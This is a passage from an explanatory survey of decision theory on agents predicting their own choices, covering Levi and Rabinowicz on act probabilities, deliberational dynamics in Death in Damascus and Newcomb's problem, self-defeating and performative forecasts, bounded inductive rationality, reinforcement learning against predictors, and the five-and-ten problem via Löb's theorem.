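Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure the probability without changing it. You commit to a bet on red at a fixed price, without knowing whether you will have to buy it or sell it. A buyer has a reason to order red and a seller has a reason to order white, but if you have no idea which you will be, you have neither reason. Let *P* be your probability of ordering red, *S* the prize and *C* the price. Buying is worth *PS* − *C* to you, and selling is worth *C* − *PS*. Suppose you judge the commitment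 by whichever role is worse for you. One of the two values is negative unless

*C* = *PS*,

so you accept only when the ratio of price to prize equals your probability. If you think red 20% likely and the prize is $1, you accept only a price of 20 cents. Rabinowicz concedes that this would rarely work in practice, because people usually have some idea which side they will have to take.

### Levi's version and his answer to Rabinowicz

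Suppose you prefer white wine to red, and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you order white. Levi treats the wine and the bet as a single decision, so you can order either wine, with or without the bet. Buying the bet for 99 cents and ordering white leaves you a cent better off than ordering white without it, and the same reasoning supports any price below $1. Your betting rate on white is therefore 1, however slight your preference. If that rate is your probability, you are certain to order white. Levi holds that an option you are certain not to take isn't open to you, so white is your only option and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, he denies that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its options.

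Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, if you have any doubt that you will order white, risking 99 cents to gain one cent is a bad idea.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the doubt doesn't apply to his example. If "buy the bet and order white" is one of your options, you can do both by choosing it. Considering the bet on its own makes sense only for someone who isn't choosing the wine. Levi calls probabilities for one's own options "a useless epiphenomenon", because the agent can't use them to calculate the expected value of its options, but he doesn't consider them incoherent.

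This deals with the case of the driver, but the argument still depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, as Levi acknowledges. Hájek finds another gap in it, because you can be certain that you will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational. You find that out by deliberating, and until you finish, both wines remain possible. Only a logically omniscient agent would know the answer without deliberating.

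### Are these probabilities any use?

Spohn had a simpler argument too. You order the wine you like best, however likely you were to order it, so the probability plays no part in the choice. The formula for expected utility in causal decision theory seems to support him. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives it as

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) *u*(*A*, *K*),

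where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things you care about depend on what you do. The probability of *A* itself doesn't appear.

Joyce thinks it is harmless for an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes his view that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". Since the probability of an act drops out of the calculation of what to do, an agent can have one without committing the fallacy, so there is no need to forbid it.

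Rabinowicz adds that starting to deliberate gives you no new evidence, so it is unclear why you should discard a probability you had good grounds for a minute earlier. He also suggests that you can use such a probability to save effort, by not looking closely at an option that seems unattractive and that you think you are unlikely to choose.

Forbidding probabilities for your own choices also rules out probabilities for some events that depend on them. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Levi accepts such consequences, even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think it 60% likely that the predictor expected you to take one box, and 95% likely that you will do what it expected, whichever choice that was. Then your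 probability of taking one box is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. Because this description gives you a probability for your own choice, Levi concludes that it doesn't present a proper decision problem. Such consequences are hard to accept when the thesis rests mainly on a disputed way of measuring belief.

### Difficult choices and questions about toast

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis because choosing wine is too easy an example. Her main example, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who has kept about 30% of their past exercise resolutions and is thinking of running a marathon. Believing they will succeed goes against the evidence, but if they believe they will probably give up, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to run.

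Vavova compares this runner with one who will certainly train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But she thinks the first runner makes a mistake if they treat the two cases alike, because giving up is up to them, while nobody controls the lottery. She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should use that knowledge to arrange support.

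She tentatively suggests that the runner might rationally put their chance of success above 30%, or hold the 30% estimate with less confidence. The first suggestion is hard to accept if the earlier resolutions were just as sincere, because keeping those was also up to the runner, and the record already reflects that.

People can also use a forecast of their own weakness as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret sooner or later. He acts badly if he tells it now to impress people, on the grounds that he would have told it anyway, but he may be doing the best he can if he tells it now because telling it later would do the friend much more damage.

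Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower thesis than Levi's. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They first argue that gaps in a person's probabilities are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, then learned something important at lunch and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. Deliberating about what to do also takes time, so it can leave the same kind of gap.

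Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining yourself for evidence of the belief. They apply this to an example in which the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether they will have toast today and also whether they expect to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question repeats the first, because the guest can answer it only by deciding.

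The guest's phone could meanwhile predict the order from past breakfasts. Liu and Price accept this, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, since it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. They also accept that someone may keep a record of an earlier probability while deliberating, and they think whether to call that record a current belief is largely a matter of terminology. The remaining thesis is that, while making a choice, you can't treat it as a fact to be discovered from evidence about yourself. This is more plausible than the betting argument, and you can still consult a forecast before deciding whether to deliberate.

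### Deliberation as a changing forecast

In *deliberational decision theory*, the agent uses the probabilities that Levi would forbid to decide what to do. In Brian Skyrms's model, the agent starts with a probability for each option, uses these to estimate the state of the world, and calculates each option's expected utility. It then raises the probability of the options that look better and repeats the process. Frank Arntzenius lets the process end in an equilibrium where several options keep some probability. Joyce uses a similar model and requires the agent to take into account all the information deliberation can provide.

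The standard example is *Death in Damascus*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him that they have an appointment tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be, and his predictions are right 90% of the time for either city. The man survives only if he and Death are in different cities.

Suppose the man thinks he is 70% likely to flee to Aleppo. He then thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the causal calculation gives going to Aleppo a value of 0.34 and staying in Damascus a value of 0.66, so he becomes less inclined to flee. Suppose he follows a simple rule and changes his probability of fleeing by the value of going minus the value of staying. His new probability is 0.70 + 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.38, and he calculates again.

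| Step | Probability he goes to Aleppo | Probability Death is there | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 38% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The next figure is 46%. He changes his mind at every step, but the probability moves less each time and approaches 50%, where the two cities look equally good. If he adjusted by 1.25 times the difference, he would swing between 70% and 30% forever. Rabinowicz cites this kind of feedback as a reason to think that people do have probabilities for the acts they are considering, because it explains why some decisions are unstable.

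If the computation in each step reduced his utility, the man would have little reason to go on, because Death finds him nine times out of ten whichever city he ends up in. In evidential decision theory, both cities are worth 0.1 from the start, so he has nothing to recalculate.

The length of deliberation matters more in Newcomb's problem. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) studies an agent who follows evidential decision theory and revises its probabilities as it deliberates. Let *a* be the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and *b* the probability if it takes both. If *a* is far larger than *b* and neither changes, the agent takes one box.

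Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that *a* and *b* should change during deliberation. As the agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires, its choice provides less and less further evidence about what the predictor did, so *a* and *b* move closer together. Once they differ by less than 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, because the certain $1,000 is worth more than the slightly better chance of a million. Skyrms assumed that the difference disappears only as the agent becomes certain of its choice, and he found that the agent can get stuck when it has almost decided on one box. In Huttegger's model the difference keeps shrinking as long as the agent deliberates, and the agent ends up taking both boxes, though it may lean toward one box for a while first. He notes that this can fail if the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that the agent can't discover by introspection.

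Huttegger acknowledges that real deliberation uses resources, but he sets this aside to compare the best versions of the two theories. If resources are limited, the agent's choice could depend on how long it can deliberate. Suppose the difference between *a* and *b* starts at 0.8 and halves at every step, so that it first falls below 0.001 at the tenth step. An agent with time for only five steps is still leaning toward one box when it stops, while the same agent with enough time would take both. Huttegger mentions that Brad Armendt (2019) allows a rational agent to stop deliberating when limited resources or other constraints require it.

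### When thinking is costly and the evidence is free

None of these authors measures the effort of deliberating and compares it with the effort of getting a forecast. Rabinowicz comes closest, with his suggestion about unlikely options, but he doesn't calculate how much effort it would save. We can make the comparison using the rule for the diner's pizza.

Suppose comparing the wines properly takes five minutes, which you value at $1, and choosing the wrong one loses you $3 worth of enjoyment. You already remember how you chose on similar evenings when you did compare them, and those choices make it 80% likely that you would settle on red tonight. Ordering red at once loses you 0.2 × $3 = 60 cents on average, which is less than $1, so it is better to skip the comparison. If red were only 60% likely, the average loss would be $1.20, and it would be better to compare.

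Spohn's argument that the probability is useless fails here because the probability that you would settle on red affects whether finding out which wine you prefer is worth a dollar, even though it doesn't affect how good the red wine is. Levi's argument also fails, because it assumes an agent that already knows which option it prefers, and you would have to spend a dollar to learn that. The betting argument still shows that a side bet is a poor way to measure your probability of choosing red, but you got your 80% by remembering past evenings instead.

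Your 80% is a forecast of the answer you would reach by deliberating, so it is evidence that you would enjoy the red wine more. Joyce's warning still applies to a forecast of what you will do, because that forecast may reflect only a habit of following forecasts.

Liu and Price's thesis also survives, but it doesn't prevent you from saving the five minutes. They compare the agent to a tennis umpiring system in which Hawk-Eye, the electronic line-calling system, has the final say. A phone that predicts Hawk-Eye's ruling saves time only if the umpire accepts its prediction instead of waiting for Hawk-Eye. Similarly, you save the dollar only if you order based on the forecast instead of deliberating, and then the forecast has no deliberation to interfere with.

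## An offer that pays you to prove the prediction wrong

Someone who orders red wine because they predicted red has no reason to make the prediction false, but other agents do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a computer program picks one of two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The contrary option pays 1 if the program, when run on this same choice, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

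| What the program picks | Safe option pays | Contrary option pays | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 | Contrary |
| Contrary | 1/2 | 0 | Safe |

Suppose the program is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), always picks the option that it believes pays more, and is logically omniscient, so it knows what it will output. Then:

1. The program picks either the safe option or the contrary one, and it knows which.
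2. Suppose it picks the safe option. Then it knows that the contrary option pays 1, which is more than 1/2, so it picks the contrary option. This contradicts the supposition.
3. Suppose it picks the contrary option. Then it knows that this option pays 0, which is less than 1/2, so it picks the safe option. This is a contradiction too.

So no such program exists. The offer is consistent, and every real program gets some payoff from it. A program that always prints "safe" earns 1/2, and one that always prints "contrary" earns 0. No deterministic program earns 1, because the contrary option is worth 1 only to a program that doesn't pick it.

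The three assumptions can't all hold, so Oesterheld and colleagues drop logical omniscience. They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but point out that in ordinary games, too, each player tries to predict what the other will do, and the other may gain by proving the prediction wrong.

### Forecasts that the agent can read

The omniscient program has a problem because it has the forecast of its own act and gains by acting against it. A much simpler machine can also act against forecasts. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you enter the forecast "green", it flashes red, and if you enter "red", it flashes green. The box is easy to build and completely deterministic. Even if you know exactly how it works, you can't give it a correct forecast.

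More computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the box acts after it receives the forecast. Ismael contrasts this with a version from a 1965 paper by the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which nobody tells the device the forecast. Instead, the device has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite. It can defy the forecast only if it finishes the calculation before it has to act.

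The same reasoning limits how quickly anyone can forecast agents in general. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, with silence counting as "no". If some method could forecast any program's answer to any question within the same time limit, we could number the programs and questions and write a new program that, given question *k*, forecasts program *k*'s answer to it and gives the opposite. The new program would have its own number, *g*, so on question *g* it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any method that works for every program must sometimes take longer than the program it forecasts. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each question, the new program reverses the entries on the diagonal.

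Lloyd's proof rules out a fast method that works for every agent and every question. It doesn't support his broader conclusion that nobody can take a shortcut through a decision, because a fast method could still work for a particular person making a particular decision. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) mentions a program he wrote that guessed whether a person would next press G or H. It was right about 70% of the time using only patterns in the earlier key presses. A person who saw each guess before pressing a key could have made it wrong every time by pressing the other one.

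Aaronson points out that, despite these arguments, Alice doesn't need much more computation to predict Bob than Bob himself uses, though in the worst case she needs about as much. A program can simulate any other program that takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input, in about *n*^2.0001 steps. He also points out that although Bob can defy a forecast that Alice tells him, she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he has acted, or send it to him encrypted and give him the key later. Bob then can't read the forecast in time to defy it, but he can still see afterward that she predicted him correctly.

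Sealing the forecast also removes the contradiction from the adversarial offer. If a predictor simulates the program, writes "safe" and seals the envelope, a program that picks the safe option makes the forecast correct and earns its 1/2.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

Some forecasts come true even though everyone has read them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on a published forecast and change the outcome. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

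Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that some voters sympathize with the underdog, so the candidate loses one point for every four points by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she loses 2.5 points and gets 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 58%, she loses two points and gets 58%, so the forecast is right.

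Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why this works in general. Let *ŷ* be the published forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) the outcome it leads to, both between 0 and 1. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. The graph of *R* runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point

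*R*(*y\**) = *y\**.

Publishing *y\** makes *y\** come true. In the election, *R*(*ŷ*) = 0.725 − 0.25*ŷ*, and the solution is 0.58.

Ismael's box has no such point because it has only two forecasts and two outcomes, and its response jumps from one to the other. An election with a single voter who always votes against the forecast winner would be just as unpredictable. With millions of voters, each one changes the total very little, so treating the response as continuous is a reasonable approximation.

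The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much the public will believe the forecast. In some cases, though, the forecaster can find it by trial and error. If the pollster in our example starts with 60% and then always publishes the previous election's result, the successive forecasts are 60%, 57.5%, 58.1% and 58.0%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine learning, where developers retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model don't affect the data too strongly.

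*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomize can make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes the outcome. Suppose a box takes as its forecast the probability that it will flash green. It flashes green if that number is below 50% and red otherwise, so no single forecast is accurate. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49.9% and 50%, the box flashes green half the time, which almost exactly matches the average forecast. Perdomo's method finds such forecasts by observing outcomes, without knowing in advance how outcomes depend on the forecast.

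Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Anyone who knows the box's rule can tell from the announced number which light will flash, while the forecast gives only even odds. Another example is a diner who orders pizza with whatever probability is forecast. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has the largest average squared error of any forecast the diner could receive, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would come true every time.

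### Learning to take the half

Oesterheld and colleagues want a definition of rationality that an agent with limited computing power can satisfy in the adversarial offer. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In round *t*, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as *eₜ*, and then receives the actual reward *rₜ*.

The agent compares its own choices with *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a program that names an option in each round and promises a reward *hₜ* for taking it. The agent considers every hypothesis that is efficiently computable, meaning that it runs within a set time limit, which may grow with the number of rounds. It *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the promised reward is higher than its own estimate, and it *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option that the hypothesis names. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

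- **No overestimation.** The average of *eₜ* − *rₜ* over the first *T* rounds is at most zero in the limit as *T* grows.
- **Coverage.** If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often, and the tests must justify the rejections. The hypothesis's record, the sum of *rₜ* − *hₜ* over the test rounds, has to fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

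So the agent may set its estimates below a tempting promise only if it keeps checking and the rewards keep falling short.

Suppose the agent faces the adversarial offer in every round. One hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's own estimate is at least 1/2 from some round onward. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. The contrary option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of the rounds to average 1/2.

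Another hypothesis always recommends the contrary option and predicts a reward of 1. Every test of it yields 0 and lowers its record by 1, so the agent is entitled to reject it. The contradiction doesn't return, because the definition uses only rewards the agent receives, not what the contrary option would have paid in rounds when the agent took the safe one. The record counts rewards, so a hypothesis gets no credit just because the agent follows its recommendation.

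Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. In each round, it bids the predicted reward or its budget, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner's budget goes down by the bid and up by the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent estimates eventually gets another test. But the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so mistakes become rare.

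With one of the allowance rules they suggest, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the auction has only two hypotheses, where number 1 is "take the safe option and expect 1/2" and number 2 is "take the contrary option and expect 1". The first spends 1/2 when it wins and gets 1/2 back. The second needs a budget of more than 1/2 to outbid the first, and it loses the whole bid when it wins. Its allowance in round *n* is 1/(4*n*), so after each loss it can't win again until the round number is about seven times as high. It wins about seven times in the first million rounds, and the agent loses about 3.5 out of a possible 500,000 as a result.

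The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, for the same reason that Alice needs slightly more than Bob. If the agent had only as much time as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, name a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the named option, so it could never test the hypothesis and would have no grounds for rejecting it.

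### The price of a distant digit of pi

The theory also answers Savage's puzzle about betting on a remote digit of pi. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Computing that digit is probably infeasible. If nobody can guess it better than chance, it seems rational to value the first option at 1/2 and take the 0.6.

A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to do this if it faces many such bets. Suppose that in round *t* it chooses between the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi and a certain payment *xₜ*. The hypothesis "take *xₜ* and expect *xₜ*" is always exactly right, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *xₜ*. Another hypothesis is "take the digit and expect 0.49". If the agent can't pick out the rounds in which the digit is 1, tests of this hypothesis pay about 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test and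 the agent can't go on rejecting it. The same holds for 0.499 and any other value below 1/2, so in the limit the estimates are also at least 1/2.

Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least the larger of 1/2 and *xₜ* on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when *xₜ* is below 1/2 and the payment when *xₜ* is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It therefore values the digit as it would a coin toss, without having computed the digit.

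### No advice for a single decision

None of this determines what an agent should do the first time it sees such a bet. The two conditions concern averages in the limit, so an agent could make a million foolish choices first and still satisfy them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, saying that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing time on any given problem, and that theirs doesn't give the odds at which to bet on an unproved mathematical conjecture. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies to a particular machine with a particular time limit, but it is generally hard to design a program that achieves it.

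For a single adversarial offer, a designer can use the table instead. A deterministic program earns 1/2 if it picks the safe option and 0 if it picks the contrary option, so the designer should write one that picks the safe option, and can do so without first asking what the program will do.

Researchers on learning often use another standard, that an agent's average *regret* should go to zero. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round. If it takes the safe option, it earns 1/2 when the contrary option would have paid 1, and if it takes the contrary option, it earns nothing when the safe option would have paid 1/2. Randomizing can solve this if the environment can't predict the random numbers, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a rational agent should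 have to randomize. They also show that minimizing regret can mean earning less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes both boxes earns 1/4 and has no regret.

### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play a game against each other repeatedly, many outcomes are possible. A player's *maximin* payoff is the best payoff it can guarantee with a fixed choice, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes as close to that pattern as you like. Each agent's average payoff in the limit is always at least its maximin payoff.

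In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a suspect who confesses gets at most five years. If both stay silent, each gets only one year, so two of these agents can learn to stay silent almost all the time. Economists call older results of this kind "folk theorems". In those results, players in a repeated game cooperate because they fear later punishment. These agents care only about the reward in the current round, so fear of punishment can't explain their cooperation.

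The proof produces cooperation by arranging when the agents test their hypotheses. Both agents stay silent in most rounds. In a few randomly chosen rounds, one agent tests its hypotheses while the other makes the choice that is worst for the tester. The agent therefore tests the hypothesis that it will go free if it confesses only when its partner confesses too, and each test ends in five years in prison. The hypothesis builds up a bad record, even though confessing in an ordinary round would have set the agent free. The definition allows this because it doesn't require the test rounds to be typical. So the theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that two agents built separately would cooperate.

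### Policies that the agent has no reason to leave

Most learning programs in use weren't designed for such offers. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study what happens to ordinary ones when the environment can predict them. They consider *value-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their model, the environment responds to the agent's policy, including its probability of choosing each action, as well as to the action it takes.

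They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the environment expects that policy. In symbols, if *q_π*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a* when the agent follows policy *π*, then

*π*(*a*) > 0 only if *q_π*(*a*) = max over *b* of *q_π*(*b*).

For an agent that meets many situations, this has to hold in each of them. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every situation the agent keeps meeting. They assume that the agent takes the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other action were better under the final policy, accurate estimates would eventually show it, and the agent would switch.

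The policy an agent settles on may still be a bad one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, depending on the prediction, and the other box holds 5. Whatever policy the predictor expects, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so always taking both is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. If the predictor foresees each actual choice instead of the policy, the agent can learn from its rewards that taking one box pays more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents also learn to take one box when doing so reliably pays more.

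In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. Some learners can't reach it, such as an *ε-greedy* agent, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for an occasional random choice. It never mixes evenly, and its policy keeps changing. Using a relative of the theorem behind Simon's election forecasts, Bell and colleagues prove that every environment of the kind they study has a strongly ratifiable policy if it responds continuously to the agent's policy, but a learner may never find one. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, against an opponent that copied the learner's probabilities, the learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

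The adversarial offer shows the difference between a ratifiable policy and the best one if we let the program randomize. (Neither paper works out this case.) Suppose the program picks the safe option with probability *p*, and the payoff of the contrary option depends on a separate run with its own random numbers. The contrary option then pays *p* on average, and the program as a whole earns

*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*) × *p*.

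The program's average earnings are highest at *p* = 3/4, where it earns 9/16, slightly more than the 1/2 that the safe option pays. But at that point the contrary option pays 3/4 on average, so a value-based learner starts choosing it more often. The learner can settle only at *p* = 1/2, where both options pay 1/2.

Bell and colleagues think that self-driving cars face a similar problem. Suppose a company lets a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents. Once the company sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut in front of them. The cars then take longer to arrive and lose some of the safety benefit. The experiment measured the value of driving carefully on a given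 day, but the company needed to know the value of being a car that everyone expects to drive carefully.

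## An agent that finds a proof of what it will do

A program that has a copy of its own code can try to prove what it will do. If its proof system is reliable, any forecast it proves will be true, but the program can still choose badly. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program makes no logical error yet takes $5 when it could have taken $10.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out the problem with two short programs. The first is the world, which pays $5 if the agent takes a five-dollar bill and $10 if it takes a ten-dollar bill. The second is the agent, which knows both programs. It spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form

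"if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*",

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the bills really pay 5 and 10, you would expect it to take the $10. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns proof systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove that if a statement *P* is provable, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *P* itself. With □*P* for "*P* is provable",

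□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

A system can prove the harmless-looking claim "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that when *P* is a contradiction, this theorem becomes Gödel's result that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself. Logicians can construct *L* so that it is provably equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose the system has already proved □*P* → *P*. It can then reason as follows:

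1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *P*" is provable too, because it is equivalent to *L*.
2. The system can check a proof of *L*, so "*L* is provable" is also provable.
3. From these two, *P* is provable, and therefore *P* is true.
4. So if *L* is provable, then *P*. This is *L* itself, so the system has now proved *L*.
5. Since *L* is provable, *P* follows.

### How the agent ends up with $5

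Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent's proof system can reason about the agent like this:

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of *P*.
3. In *P*, the $5 bill pays more than the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5.
4. The world pays $5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
5. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
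6. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching eventually. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for searches of limited length, which holds once the limit is above some threshold. He used it to show that programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how much longer the proof of *P* may have to be than the proof that *P* is true if provable. So we know that the agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough, but we don't know how long it has to search.

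### A valid proof and a bad choice

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but its conclusion that an option is bad holds only because the agent finds the proof and then doesn't take the option. "If I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true of this agent, because it never takes the $10. To choose well, the agent needs to know what it would get if it did take the $10, which neither statement establishes.

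A designer can answer that question by replacing the agent with a different program. A program that always takes the $10 gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is easy from the outside, because the designer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent is part of the world it reasons about and can't replace itself this way.

The spurious proof is a forecast of what the agent will do, and the forecast comes true because the agent follows it. The mistake would therefore not show up in the agent's record.

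The online reference entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the mistake, in which someone reasons that they always take the larger amount, so if they take the $5, it must be the larger amount, and therefore they should take it. People don't make this mistake with real money. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows they will take the $10 may well have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. These ideas do no harm because they are about the worse option, whereas the agent's absurd idea is about the $10, the better option.

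### The order of the search

The agent described so far is biased, because it takes the $5 if it finds any proof in favor of doing so and takes the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof that compares the two options and take the one the proof favors. Its choice would then depend on which proof it found first.

Suppose a self-driving car has to choose between a fast route that arrives at 1 p.m. and a slow one that arrives at 2 p.m. It considers arrival times of 1, 2 and 3 p.m. for each route, which gives nine statements such as "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 1, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2". It shuffles them, tries to prove each in turn, and acts on the first one it proves. If the first in the list is "fast at 3, slow at 2", the car has the same problem as the agent with the two bills. If that statement were provable, the car would prove it and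 take the slow route. The statement would then be true, because the car would arrive at 2 and never take the fast route. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the passenger arrives an hour later than necessary. If the first statement is "fast at 1, slow at 3", the same argument shows that the car takes the fast route. That is the right choice, but the car makes it partly because of a spurious claim about the slow route.

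Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly how the order in which a simple agent checks possible payoffs affects its choice. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned anything about its situation.) For each option, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove, using an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement is provable. He proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it checks for each option. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the $10 bill, it takes the $5 bill when the first payoff it checks is $0 for the $10 bill and more than $0 for the $5 bill. Once the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, every claim about what the $10 would pay becomes provable,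 so it records whichever claim it checks first.

The spurious proof works only if this agent also knows its own search order, because the agent has to prove which payoff it will record. Benson-Tilsen notes that otherwise the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and the system would be inconsistent.

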